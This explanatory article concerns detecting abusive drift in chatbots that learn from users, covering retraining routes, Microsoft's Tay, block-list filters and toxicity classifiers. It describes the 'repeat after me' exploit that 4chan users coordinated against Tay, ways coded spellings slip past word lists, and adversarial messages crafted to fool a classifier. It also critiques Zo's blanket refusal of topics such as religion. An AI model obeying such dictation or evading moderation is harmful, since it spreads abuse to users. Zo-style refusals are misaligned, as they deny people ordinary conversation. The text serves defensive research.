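# Detecting abusive drift in chatbots that learn from their users

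## How chatbots learn from users, and what abusive drift means

A learning chatbot is a conversational system whose later behaviour depends on what users said to it or how they rated its answers. Nearly all current ones run on a language model, a neural network that writes text piece by piece and whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in training, and many keep adjusting them after release because ordinary users raise subjects and make requests that paid testers never think of. Some users are also rude, or enjoy teaching a chatbot to be rude. The best-known case is Microsoft's Tay, which the company switched off within a day of its launch in 2016, but a chatbot can also get worse so slowly that no single day's answers look alarming.

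That slow change is abusive drift, a rise over time in how often a chatbot answers comparable inputs with insults, hate, threats or harassment. Much of the difficulty in detecting it comes from deciding which inputs are comparable. Some comes from how users' words enter the system, which can happen by four routes.

### Four routes from users to the chatbot

The first is retraining on conversations, or dialog-based learning. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta logs conversations, filters them for privacy and safety, removes near-duplicates and keeps a sample. Candidate models then write several answers to each sampled prompt, and a reward model (a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer) scores them. Meta adds the best answer to the training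 set if its score clears a threshold. Users therefore mostly supply the prompts, while models write the answers that the next version learns to imitate. Meta deployed eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025, typically testing each on a tenth of the traffic for a week. Once a version goes into general use, all users talk to it, including those whose conversations weren't used to train it.

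A cruder method is to train the model to imitate the users themselves. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, tried this with a small version of BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta had opened to adults in the United States. When they added the human side of the logged conversations to the training data, the share of replies that their reward model rated good fell from about 83 to 79 percent. This share measures general quality, of which abuse is only a part, but they say a likely reason for the drop is that the logs contained many low-quality and even toxic human messages.

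The second route is training on ratings, which requires much less from each user. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that users of Meta's assistant can attach to an answer. Each stored record contains up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the answer, and a single bit for whether the answer received a heart. They trained a reward model on a million of these records to estimate how likely any answer is to receive a heart. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot's weights to favour answers with high estimates, while also applying separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. One round took a day or two on 256 processors. Only about 0.1 percent of the assistant's messages receive a heart, so a small and probably unusual group of users helps decide how the chatbot talks to everyone else.

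Either kind of retraining can run faster than this. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes using live user interactions to produce a new checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) every five hours. Composer is a coding assistant, so this example is relevant only to the pace of retraining, not to abuse.

Persistent memory leaves the model's weights unchanged. The system saves notes about a user or a task and reads them back in later conversations. BlenderBot 3 had this kind of memory in 2022. A note can take effect in the next conversation, and it normally affects only the user it belongs to, unless several people share the memory. Memory can itself cause drift, which a test of the model without its memory will miss.

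The last route is the text of the current conversation. A language model takes in the conversation so far each time it writes an answer, so a user's earlier messages affect its later replies. The effect need not outlast the chat and doesn't reach other users, but it is immediate and can be large. Xu and colleagues tested this by sorting excerpts from BlenderBot 3's logs into four levels, from safe to very hostile, and having one fixed model continue them without the public version's safety filter. The share of safe replies fell from 98.2 percent at the mildest level to 90.0, 79.6 and finally 64.2 percent at the most hostile. The routes can also interact, because conversations that have turned hostile are stored in the same logs from which a company draws its next training set.

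### What counts as drift

A little notation helps here. Write $a_t(x)$ for the probability that the chatbot, as it stands at time $t$, gives an abusive answer to input $x$. Now fix a collection of inputs and give each a weight $q(x)$ that never changes. The quantity of interest is

$$A_t = \sum_x q(x)\, a_t(x)$$

and abusive drift is a rise in $A_t$ over time. For the two retraining routes, $x$ is best taken as the whole conversation up to the answer, and $t$ runs over versions of the chatbot. For a chatbot that sours within one long chat, $x$ has to be the latest message alone and $t$ counts turns, because otherwise the input is different at every step and there is nothing to compare.

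A company's logs contain something else. Users choose the inputs, and their choices change, so the rate of abuse in the logs is

$$L_t = \sum_x p_t(x)\, a_t(x)$$

where $p_t(x)$ is the share of input $x$ in what people happened to send at time $t$. $L_t$ can climb while every $a_t(x)$ stands still.

BlenderBot 3 gives a feel for the size of this effect. Crowdworkers judged 0.59 percent of its replies inappropriate in standard conversations and 2.4 percent in adversarial ones, and the adversarial ones made up about 30 percent of the total. Together that comes to 1.1 percent. Had the adversarial share doubled to 60 percent, the overall figure would have risen to about 1.7 percent, half as much again, from an unchanged chatbot. (Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial when a safety classifier flagged more than 5 percent of its messages. If the chatbot's own messages counted towards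 that 5 percent, some of the contrast is built in.)

In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) avoided that problem by choosing the inputs themselves. They fed forum posts to two chatbots that did not learn from them. Posts from the politics board of 4chan, a forum known for its toxicity, drew toxic replies 8.4 percent of the time from one chatbot and 7.0 percent from the other. For posts from four Reddit communities, the rates were 1.0 to 3.6 percent. A chatbot that became popular with 4chan users would therefore appear to deteriorate sharply, even if it had not changed.

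Si and colleagues used Perspective, a Google service that scores how toxic a text is, to decide which replies were toxic. The second look-alike arises when such a measuring tool changes, or when people's idea of what counts as abuse does. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) took about 99,000 text fragments that Perspective had scored by September 2020 and ran them through the service again, unchanged, in February 2023. The number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46 percent by those counts (the paper's text gives 49). A chatbot that was getting worse over that period could have looked steady, or even improved. Human judges pose a similar problem. Nie and colleagues report that the questions they put to annotators evolved during the project, and that they also added and dropped automatic metrics.

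Each look-alike has a partial remedy. To guard against changing inputs, a developer can give every version of the chatbot the same probe set, a fixed set of test inputs. Han and colleagues did this with 10,000 prompts, though they compared predicted hearts rather than abuse. A probe set written last year may miss the subject on which the chatbot has since become abusive. To guard against a changing tool, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that anyone who keeps a running comparison of models also keep a control set of old texts and rescore it each time a model joins. If the scores of the old texts have shifted, the tool has changed.

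A chatbot can also be abusive from the first day, in which case the abuse is not drift. Luda, a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, launched on Facebook Messenger in December 2020. Its maker, Scatter Lab, suspended it within three weeks over demeaning remarks about minorities. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, the national privacy regulator found that Luda picked its replies from a store of about 100 million messages written by real women in their twenties. The Diplomat's *Chatbot Gone Awry Starts Conversations About AI Ethics in South Korea* (2021) says users trained Luda to produce hate speech, but Scatter Lab's chief executive said, in a report by Choi for Asia Economy, that it would not immediately apply users' conversations to its learning. He had an interest in saying so, but the regulator's finding fits his account better. Users'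 screenshots would look much the same whether they had taught the chatbot something or had steered a fixed chatbot towards a bad stored reply.

### Four measures of a detector

Whatever does the flagging will make mistakes, and four numbers describe them. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Abusive | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
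| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all responses that are abusive, here 100 in 10,000, or 1 percent, close to the rate the crowdworkers found for BlenderBot 3. Recall is the share of abusive responses that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags, here 495 of 9,900, or 5 percent. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are abusive, here 90 of 585, or about 15 percent. Most flagged responses are harmless, despite the detector's seemingly good error rates, because harmless responses are far more common than abusive ones. At a base rate of 10 percent, the same detector would have a precision of 67 percent.

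For drift the consequence is worse than a pile of false alarms. With base rate $b$, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, the share of responses that get a flag is

$$F = f + b\,(r - f)$$

Suppose the chatbot becomes abusive twice as often, with $b$ rising from 1 to 2 percent. Flags per 10,000 responses rise from 585 to 670, an increase of about 15 percent that a busy week could hide. If instead the chatbot does not change but a detector update raises $f$ from 5 to 6 percent, flags rise to 684. A chart of daily flags would show a slightly larger increase from the harmless update than from the doubling of abuse.

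User reports have the opposite weakness. BlenderBot 3's users marked about 0.10 percent of its replies as inappropriate, while crowdworkers found that 1.1 percent were. Crowdworkers also reviewed the replies that users had marked and judged 45.8 percent of them to be good. At most 54 percent of the marked replies were therefore inappropriate, which means that users caught about one in twenty inappropriate replies, or fewer. These figures are only a rough guide to abuse, because "inappropriate" is a wider category, but a company that relied on complaints would have missed nearly all the inappropriate replies.

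### Where a monitor can sit

The earliest place to put a monitor is on incoming text. Meta's character system, for instance, rejects prompts that its classifiers flag as unsafe. A monitor here measures what users send, which helps determine whether $p_t$ has shifted, and it can block some provocation before it reaches the model. However, it cannot establish how the chatbot answers. In the 4chan test by Si and colleagues, about six in ten of the smaller chatbot's toxic replies followed a post that Perspective had scored as harmless.

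A monitor can also check training data after it is logged and before the model learns from it. Nie and colleagues filter their sampled traffic at this stage. Ratings are harder to check. Han and colleagues noticed that their reward model sometimes penalized proper refusals, because users seldom send a heart after a refusal. They tried to clean the data with a light safety classifier, saw only marginal improvement, and relied on the separate safety reward instead. One plausible reason is that a classifier finds nothing offensive in a polite refusal with no heart, since the harmful signal is in the pattern of ratings across many records.

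Developers can test an updated model before release. At Meta, a new version had to pass both an automatic evaluation and a review by red-teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave. The probe set is well suited to this stage because the tester controls the inputs and can compare versions directly. But only the two retraining routes produce a new version to test. Memory notes and live conversations change a chatbot's behavior after this testing, and a five-hour release cycle leaves human reviewers little time.

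The effects of all four routes come together only in the chatbot's outgoing text. BlenderBot 3 used a classifier to check this text and replaced anything judged unsafe with a canned reply. Scatter Lab used a list of banned words, which its chief executive called insufficient in an interview with Chae (2021), in *Lee Lu-da 2.0*. The company had collected the words in a pilot with about 2,000 people, but 820,000 then talked to Luda. An outgoing filter that works also hides drift from anyone who studies only the replies users received, so it is more useful to track how often the filter blocks or replaces a reply. However, that count also changes with the inputs and with updates to the filter.

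The remaining place to monitor is inside the model, in its activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes on the way to each word. A monitor there might detect a change before it shows in the wording of any answer. It needs access that outside auditors rarely have, and someone must first work out which patterns of activations go with abuse. None of the safety checks that Nie and colleagues list for Meta's characters uses activations.

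## Tay and the word-list filters of its time, to 2018

The first chatbots to learn from the public stored what people typed and reused it. Cleverbot, on the web since 1997, searches its past conversations for something a person once wrote at a similar point and replies with it. SimSimi, a South Korean chatbot from 2002, lets users teach it replies to specific phrases. The instant-messaging bot SmarterChild, another early example, repeated other users' statements to keep people talking (Fortune, 2016). Bots like these can repeat an insult once it is stored, without a training run.

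In a Hacker News comment that Russell Thomas reprinted on his blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a programmer describes a chatbot that began making racist remarks a day or two after it went live. The programmer found the cause, one particularly hostile user, only by reading the logs, which is possible when a bot has few users. The programmer left the bot running out of curiosity, and after some months of conversation with other people, it made racist remarks less often but didn't stop. The anecdote is anonymous and gives no counts, but it describes abusive drift and a partial recovery.

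### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft released Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. The bot imitated a 19-year-old American girl for an audience aged 18 to 24, according to Wired's *It's Your Fault Microsoft's Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk* (2016). IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) reports that engineers trained it on anonymized public data and material from professional comedians, and expected it to learn more patterns of speech from the people who talked to it.

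New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) reports that Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets in the 16 hours between its first and its last, which is about 100 a minute. A Verge report archived by the AI Incident Database (2016) puts the last tweet just past midnight, so the first must have gone out at around eight in the morning.

Thomas's post in Exploring Possibility Space gives the most exact times for what happened in between. At 11:00 the first thread about Tay appeared on 4chan's politics board, whose posts Si and colleagues later fed to two chatbots. For several hours its users provoked Tay more or less at random, apparently without knowing how it worked, and Thomas judges that this did it little harm. At about 16:50 somebody discovered that Tay would repeat any text that followed the words "repeat after me", and five minutes later another user posted instructions on the board. Thomas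 doesn't give a time zone, so his times may differ from The Verge's by a few hours. At face value, they leave seven hours in which anyone could dictate to Tay, and at its average rate it would have posted some 42,000 tweets in that time.

According to IEEE Spectrum, Tay posted its first highly offensive tweets "only a few hours" after the launch. They included praise for Hitler, conspiracy theories about the 11 September 2001 attacks and a wish that feminists would die. Microsoft began deleting the worst of them and told reporters that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns" and that the company was making adjustments. Microsoft then took Tay offline.

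IEEE Spectrum writes that a troubling percentage of Tay's 96,000 tweets were abusive but gives no figure. The number needn't have been large. Alex Champandard, who ran a Twitter bot that made paintings, told Popular Science in *Here’s How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot* that people push reply bots into this kind of behavior even if it works only 0.05 percent of the time. At that rate, Tay would have posted 48 abusive tweets, enough to fill a day of screenshots but far too few to show up in any average.

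Two days after the launch, Peter Lee apologized on Microsoft's behalf in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that his team had built in "a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups, and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. He blamed a coordinated attack in which some people exploited a vulnerability, and admitted to a "critical oversight for this specific attack".

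The claim about filtering surprised people who built bots. Fortune reported that Microsoft had apparently installed no automatic filter on specific terms. But some filtering did exist. Thomas captured what looks like a prepared answer about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the games industry. Microsoft hasn't explained the discrepancy, but both reports could be right if it filtered by topic rather than by word, or if it checked the replies Tay composed but not the text users dictated.

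Tay came back briefly by accident on 30 March. Meyer (2016), in *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously*, reports that it produced no racism this time but got stuck in a loop. Several times a second, it told itself and other accounts that they were too fast and should take a rest, which flooded the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Counting identical tweets would have caught this message, which a list of banned words would have missed.

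### How much Tay learned

Only learned behaviour is drift, and "repeat after me" may have involved no learning. If the command worked from the start, a message telling Tay to repeat a slur would have produced the slur as reliably in the morning as at night. In the notation of the previous section, $a_t(x)$ for that message would have been close to 1 all day, and the change at 16:55 would have been in $p_t(x)$, the share of users who sent it. The abuse rate in the logs, $L_t$, would then have risen sharply while $A_t$, the rate on a fixed set of inputs, stayed flat.

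Davi Ottenheimer argues for this reading in *Repeat After Me* (2016), a post on his blog, flyingpenguin. He says he analysed tens of thousands of tweets and found that almost all the objectionable ones were dictated. By his account, users would dictate something vile, photograph only Tay's half of the exchange, and share the picture as proof that they had corrupted it. He published no counts, only a small sample that he calls non-random. He also cites The Verge as reaching the same conclusion from a search of Tay's tweets. The Verge did find that many of the nastiest tweets copied what users had typed, but it added in the next sentence, which Ottenheimer omits and Thomas includes, that some of the weirder ones were unprompted.

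Thomas first wrote that dictated text entered Tay's language system and became available for later replies to other people, which would be drift. He then looked for examples of such reuse, found none, and withdrew the claim. This is only mild evidence that the text wasn't reused, because a search by hand through cached Twitter threads could easily miss examples.

Microsoft's own descriptions, however, suggest that Tay learned from its users. One of its developers told BuzzFeed on launch day that talking to the bot made it smarter in how it could speak to you (Walker, 2016). Microsoft made a similar promise on its website, adding that the experience would become more personalized. That wording fits a bot that learns from everybody at once, but it equally fits one that stores information about each user, in which case a troll's messages would mainly affect Tay's replies to that troll. Dennis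 Mortensen, who ran a company that made a scheduling assistant, told Wired that Tay probably kept adding its conversations to the body of text it drew on, but he was inferring this from outside Microsoft. *Let's Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, 2018) states it as fact without citing a source, though O'Hara worked at Microsoft Research, which lends the statement some weight.

Later retellings are more confident than this evidence justifies. PromptRiskDB carries a case study from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, according to which the dictated text skewed Tay's data until the bot repeated such language to innocent users. IEEE Spectrum gives the same explanation. In its example, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that he had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, whom it called the inventor of atheism. Nobody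 had dictated that reply, but Thomas examined the same exchange and thought it was the sort of sentence any text generator produces when it draws on a large body of writing and joins associated words in the wrong way. The words may have come from the text Microsoft trained Tay on before release. Smerity argues in *TayAndYou* that they did, and that the bot was toxic before the public used it. An unprompted insult therefore isn't evidence of learning from users unless Tay gave a better answer to the same question earlier in the day.

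Ethics Unwrapped, a collection of teaching cases from the University of Texas, includes slightly stronger evidence that users influenced Tay. One user sent Tay an antisemitic conspiracy theory in hedged form, and soon afterwards Tay posted the theory without the hedge. However, Tay could have been echoing the current conversation, or the match could have been a coincidence, since the theory was common online.

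The origin of the repeat command is uncertain. Thomas guessed that developers had added it as a rule for early testing and forgotten it, and he later pointed to ALICE, an older chatbot whose freely available rules include similar commands. Ottenheimer presents this as proof, but Thomas notes that he never had access to Tay's code and could be wrong. An anonymous commenter on his blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay, called it a search engine with no AI in it. If that is true, Tay worked rather like Luda, and it could have drifted only if users' sentences entered the store it searched. IT Pro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?*, written years later, still treats it as unclear whether the command was built in or learned. Microsoft declined to tell NPR how it had written the algorithm (*Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet*, 2016),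 and it has never published the mechanism.

So dictation probably explains most, but not all, of the worst tweets. Whether Tay's answers to ordinary messages got worse over those 16 hours is unknown. Microsoft could have found out by running the same probe set in the morning and again at night, but it published no such result. Tay is therefore rather weak evidence that users can corrupt a chatbot, even though it is the most famous case. The hobbyist's bot is a better example of such corruption, though nobody can check it.

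### Could Microsoft have foreseen it?

Lee's account treats the episode as an attack that got through. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) reject that framing in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, which concerns "learning software", their term for any program that changes itself in response to its interactions. When ordinary software fails, somebody who understands the code can trace the fault and write a patch, because the program stays fixed once it is on sale. Learning software keeps changing after release in ways that depend on strangers, and if it contains a neural network, its makers may be unable to tell which part produced a given behaviour. Testing before release therefore can't establish how it will behave later, and a developer who knows this should expect to be surprised. On this view, every such system has the vulnerability that Lee described. The three had already written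 in 2008 that not knowing how an agent will eventually behave is no excuse for those who build or deploy it.

They are just as critical of the response. They call switching Tay off reactive, and say it is unclear whether Microsoft's staff noticed the abuse themselves or acted because Twitter users complained. They argue that Microsoft owed the public at least human monitoring for the first 24 hours, and claim this would have kept every offensive tweet out of sight. That is true only if people read each tweet before it is posted. At 100 tweets a minute and five seconds per tweet, this would have taken about nine people at a time, and more at busy hours. Microsoft could have afforded this for a day, and Wired points out that humans already made the final decision on answers from Facebook's assistant M. But a popular bot would soon outgrow any such team, and people reading at that speed for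 hours would miss things.

In Microsoft's favour, the company had already run a similar chatbot, Xiaoice, in China for more than a year. Millions of people used it without a comparable scandal, and Wired suggests that this success gave Microsoft the confidence to try the same in the United States. But a chatbot's good record with one set of users depends on what those users say to it as well as on the bot itself, and Twitter users said different things to Tay.

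Instructions posted on a public board are decent evidence of the coordination that Lee complained of, but it may still have been foreseeable. Fortune noted that a Coca-Cola bot had run into trouble the year before. A commenter on Thomas's blog remembers people in the chatrooms of the late 1990s getting rule-based bots to flood the room with their own source text. The game developer Zoë Quinn, a frequent target of online abuse, wrote at the time that designers should ask how somebody could use their system to hurt others.

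If Thomas is right that a developer wrote the repeat command as a rule and forgot to remove it, Tay had an ordinary defect that quality control should have found. Miller and colleagues assume that Tay adopted its users' rhetoric, so their diagnosis may not fit the case that prompted it, even if it fits learning chatbots in general. Thomas's simpler explanation is, if anything, more embarrassing for Microsoft, because a tester can check in a minute what happens when a user asks a bot to repeat something rude, whereas no tester can foresee everything that a learning system will pick up from the public.

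Miller and colleagues mostly propose caution before release, through controlled input, consenting volunteers, outside review, and openness about what the developers don't know. Two of their suggestions concern detection. They think Tay might have resisted the people talking to it if it had assessed their credibility, an idea that researchers later took up in experiments on trolls. They also point to Candid, a social media service whose software scored users' posts and withheld any that passed a cut-off. Such software can learn from conversation without producing public messages of its own.

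### How a block list works

Schlesinger and colleagues describe disbelief among Twitter bot makers that Microsoft had apparently not used a block list for Tay. A block list is a fixed list of words or patterns that a system refuses to learn, accept or say. They write that in 2017 block lists were still the standard way to handle racist vocabulary in chatbots.

A block-list filter works in three steps. It first normalises the text, reducing different ways of writing the same thing to one form. Typically it converts capitals to lowercase, strips accents and punctuation, and shortens runs of a repeated letter. It then searches the result for entries on the list. Some filters match an entry anywhere in the text, even inside a longer word, and others match whole words only. Programmers can also write patterns that cover several variants at once. Finally, if the filter finds a match, it can discard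 the message, send a prepared reply, ask the chatbot for another answer or warn the user.

To see how this goes wrong without printing any abuse, suppose that "plum" is a serious insult and the only entry on the list.

| Text | Meant as abuse? | Match anywhere | Match whole words |
|---|---|---|---|
| You plum. | Yes | Rejected | Rejected |
| You plumhead. | Yes | Rejected | Passed |
| Call a plumber. | No | Rejected | Passed |
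| I made plum jam. | No | Rejected | Rejected |
| You ploom. | Yes | Passed | Passed |
| You total Tuesday. | Yes | Passed | Passed |
| The choir sounded better the week you were ill. | Yes | Passed | Passed |
| I agree. | Depends | Passed | Passed |

If a filter bans "plum" as an insult and matches it anywhere in the text, it also blocks "plumber", which is the classic kind of false positive. Matching only whole words avoids this but lets "plumhead" through, so the operator has to choose which mistake to make. Both rules block "plum jam" because the harmless word and the insult are the same string. More aggressive normalising makes false positives more common. For example, if the filter removes spaces to catch people who spread a word out, it also blocks "soup lumps", which becomes "souplumps" and contains "plum".

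"Ploom" is a new spelling, and the operator can add it to the list once somebody notices it. "Tuesday" is harder to filter because a group of users has agreed that it stands for the insult, and adding it to the list would also block ordinary mentions of the day. The remark about the choir has no special vocabulary, so no entry could catch it without also catching harmless sentences about choirs.

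A filter that checks only the chatbot's reply can miss abuse that depends on the user's previous message. "I agree" is a friendly answer to someone who says that the weather is nice, but it endorses an insult if the user has just written that everyone from the next village is a plum. Tay also gave replies of this kind, and Wired's examples include its agreement with a conspiracy theory about the attacks of 2001. Checking the user's message as well helps when it contains a listed word, but a careful troll will avoid those words.

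These weaknesses matter more for drift than for a single bad message, because the language changes while the list does not. In another invented example, 1 percent of a chatbot's replies are abusive, and the list catches 60 percent of those while wrongly rejecting 0.1 percent of harmless replies. It therefore rejects about 70 replies in 10,000. Abuse then doubles to 2 percent, but users have taught the bot new spellings and coded words, so the list catches only 20 percent of it. Rejections fall to about 50 in 10,000, and an operator who watched that number would conclude that things were improving.

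Using the same list to filter both what the bot stores and what it says makes this blind spot worse. The list blocks only the insults it recognizes, so any abuse the bot learns is abuse the list will also miss when the bot repeats it.

In 2016, Champandard told Popular Science that "no finite keyword banlist" would solve the problem. The safe alternative is a list of permitted replies, but he thought this defeated the purpose of a bot, because its randomness makes it interesting. Researchers soon turned to trained classifiers, which score a text as a whole.

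### Zo and the cost of silence

Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, Zo, was active from 2016 to 2019. IEEE Spectrum reports that Microsoft designed it to shut down conversations about contentious topics, including politics and religion. If a user kept pressing one of these topics, Zo told them it was better than them and left the conversation.

This removes many chances to say something terrible. It also treats someone who mentions their religion in passing much like someone trying to provoke the bot. The parting line, like an outgoing filter's canned replies, also hides whether the answers it replaces are getting worse.

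Schlesinger and colleagues argue against this whole approach. They begin with wordfilter, an openly available block list for Twitter bots. It discards a message if any part of it matches an entry. Its author, Kazemi, said he was willing to lose a few words like "homogenous" and "Pakistan", which happen to contain slurs, to avoid letting slurs through. The three researchers answer that Pakistan is an entire country, and that a bot that can't say its name makes the country and its diaspora invisible. People of Pakistani descent, whom the block list entry is meant to protect, are also the people most likely to want to mention Pakistan.

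They also point out that a word list can't distinguish a group's reclaimed use of a word from an abusive one, because the string is the same. The novelist Gloria Naylor, for example, wrote about relatives who used a racist slur among themselves in ways that stripped it of the meaning white people gave it. The researchers add that deleting the string doesn't remove racism from a conversation, because racism is in what people say about each other as well as in the words they use.

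Their own chat with Zo in September 2017 illustrates this. They mentioned A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian group that blends hip-hop with First Nations music. Zo didn't recognise the group, so they asked it to look them up. When they later asked what it thought, Zo answered "Choctaw", the name of an Indigenous people from the south-east of North America. The word is inoffensive by itself, and the reply offends only because, in this context, it treats one Indigenous nation as interchangeable with any other. This is a real example of the failure that "I agree" represents in the table. They also found that Zo could name many white electronic musicians but had trouble with Black hip-hop artists.

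A substring filter with the slur on its list will certainly block "Pakistan", because the slur is part of the word. The paper gives examples but no counts, so it doesn't show how many people lost messages this way or how many messages they lost. Kazemi's choice is reasonable for the sort of bot he had in mind, which posts random text to Twitter with nobody watching. Discarding a message there does no harm, while publishing a slur does a good deal. In a conversation, however, discarding a message leaves somebody without an answer. False positives therefore do more harm as a bot becomes more useful, and they affect some users more than others. They can also mislead a monitor that tracks rejections, since these will rise if many users from Pakistan join.

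As an alternative, the researchers propose collecting conversations in which people talk about race well, and training bots on those. They also suggest linking specialised bots, so that one that can't handle a conversation can hand it over to another. These proposals are meant for building better chatbots and wouldn't show an operator whether an existing one was getting worse.

### What a list can still do

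A block list has some advantages that more sophisticated methods can't match. It is fast enough to check a message for thousands of terms in one pass, so Tay's 100 tweets a minute would have been a trivial load. Anyone can read the list, see which entry caused a message to be rejected, and object to it. It also catches every listed term that appears in a form it normalises correctly. If Microsoft had run even a short list over everything Tay was about to post, including text that users dictated, the tweets containing well-known slurs wouldn't have appeared. Praise for Hitler is harder to filter, because listing his name would have stopped much of it but would also have blocked legitimate replies, such as help with a student's history essay.

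A word list also gives the same result for the same text every time, as long as nobody edits it, whereas Perspective's scores for old texts shifted within a few years. An operator can therefore run the same probe set on each version of a chatbot and count the listed words in its answers. A rise greater than chance would explain shows that the chatbot has changed, but a count that stays at zero shows only that it isn't using those words.

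## Classifiers trained to recognise abusive language, from 2017

A toxicity classifier is a model that takes in a whole text and scores how likely it is to be abusive. It could therefore catch the remark about the choir, which no block list can. Its developers train it on texts that people have labelled as abusive or harmless, rather than writing rules about words. A training program adjusts the model until its scores match the labels.

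### From labelled comments to a score

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) built a typical classifier in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*. They used the Wikipedia Toxic Comments dataset, a collection of remarks from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. They merged its labels, such as threat, insult and identity hate, into a single class, "offensive", which covered about a tenth of the comments. They trained on 80 percent of the data and kept the rest for tuning and testing. Their model was BERT, a language model already trained on English text, with an extra layer that outputs one number. Training raised that number for offensive comments and lowered it for safe ones, and the classifier labelled a comment offensive if its number passed a threshold.

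On the test comments, this classifier had a precision of 85 percent and a recall of 82 percent. Researchers often combine precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one figure, the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Here it comes to 83 percent. A simpler model, which averages the meanings of the separate words in a comment, reached 71.

Jigsaw, a Google unit that had helped collect the Wikipedia comments, launched the scoring service Perspective in 2017. Si and colleagues later used it on chatbots. A publisher or researcher sends Perspective a short text and receives a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along with scores for threats, insults, profanity and a few other attributes. The service is free, and Jigsaw (2021) reported that it was processing 500 million requests a day. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that use or study it, including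 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service for its Perspective API. Jigsaw accepted requests for access only until February 2026 and offers no help with moving to another tool.

### What a flag is worth when abuse is rare

Suppose 0.2 percent of a chatbot's responses are abusive, and a classifier has 66 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate. For 100,000 responses, that gives the following counts.

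| | Abusive | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 132 | 998 | 1,130 |
| Not flagged | 68 | 98,802 | 98,870 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

Only 132 of the 1,130 flags are right, or about 12 percent. With base rate $b$, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, the general formula for precision is

$$P = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

A precision figure is therefore of little use without knowing how much of the test set was abusive. The classifier that Dinan and colleagues trained on Wikipedia comments had 85 percent precision on a test set in which about one comment in ten was offensive. The published figures imply a false-positive rate of roughly 1.5 percent. With the same recall and false-positive rate on a chatbot with a base rate of 0.2 percent, its precision would be about 10 percent.

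In the invented example, human reviewers read between eight and nine flagged responses for each abusive one. If the chatbot writes a million responses a day, they have 11,300 flags to check. At 30 seconds each, this takes 94 hours, a day's work for a dozen people. Reviewers never see the 680 abusive responses that the classifier missed. Those who keep finding nothing wrong are also likely to start dismissing flags out of habit. Pozzobon and colleagues warn that people who review highly toxic text risk lasting psychological damage.

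Reviewing flagged responses is, however, useful for detecting drift. If abuse doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 percent of responses, flags per 100,000 responses rise only from 1,130 to 1,260, but the number that reviewers confirm doubles from 132 to 264. Reviewers can check a random sample rather than every flag. In 500 flags, they would expect to confirm about 58 before the increase and 105 after it. In 500 responses drawn at random from all traffic, they would expect to find one abusive response before and two after, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. This method works only while the new abuse looks enough like the old for the classifier to flag it.

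A stricter threshold can save reviewers' time, but it can also miss much more abuse. For half of the flags to be right in this example, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.13 percent with no loss of recall. In *Toxicity Detection for Free*, Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) tested Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained for moderation, on users' prompts from a large collection of real chats, not on chatbots' responses. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it caught 67.5 percent of the toxic prompts, close to the invented detector. At 0.1 percent, it caught 7.3 percent. With a base rate of 0.2 percent, its precision would be about 12 percent at the first setting and 13 percent at the second, so the stricter threshold would lose nine-tenths of the catches for almost no gain in precision.

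Other detectors lose less recall at low false-positive rates. On the same prompts, OpenAI's moderation service still had a recall of 63.7 percent at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, so more than half of its flags would be right. But on a second, harder set of prompts, its recall at that rate was 6.1 percent. A company can't tell from either result how well the service would work on its own chatbot. It would have to label a sample of the chatbot's responses to find out.

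### Three rounds of attack and one of conversation

After building their classifier, Dinan and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write offensive messages that it would mark as safe. Workers were to consider a message offensive if it would not be acceptable in a friendly conversation with someone they had just met online. Each worker could earn up to five points, with two tries at each point. Once the researchers had 1,000 messages that the classifier had wrongly marked as safe, they retrained it on these and all the earlier data, then began another round. From the second round on, a message had to be marked as safe by both the original classifier and the newest one.

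Workers averaged 4.56 points in the first round, 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Having to beat two classifiers explains little of this decline, because fewer than 1 percent of all the messages workers sent got past the newer classifier but not the original.

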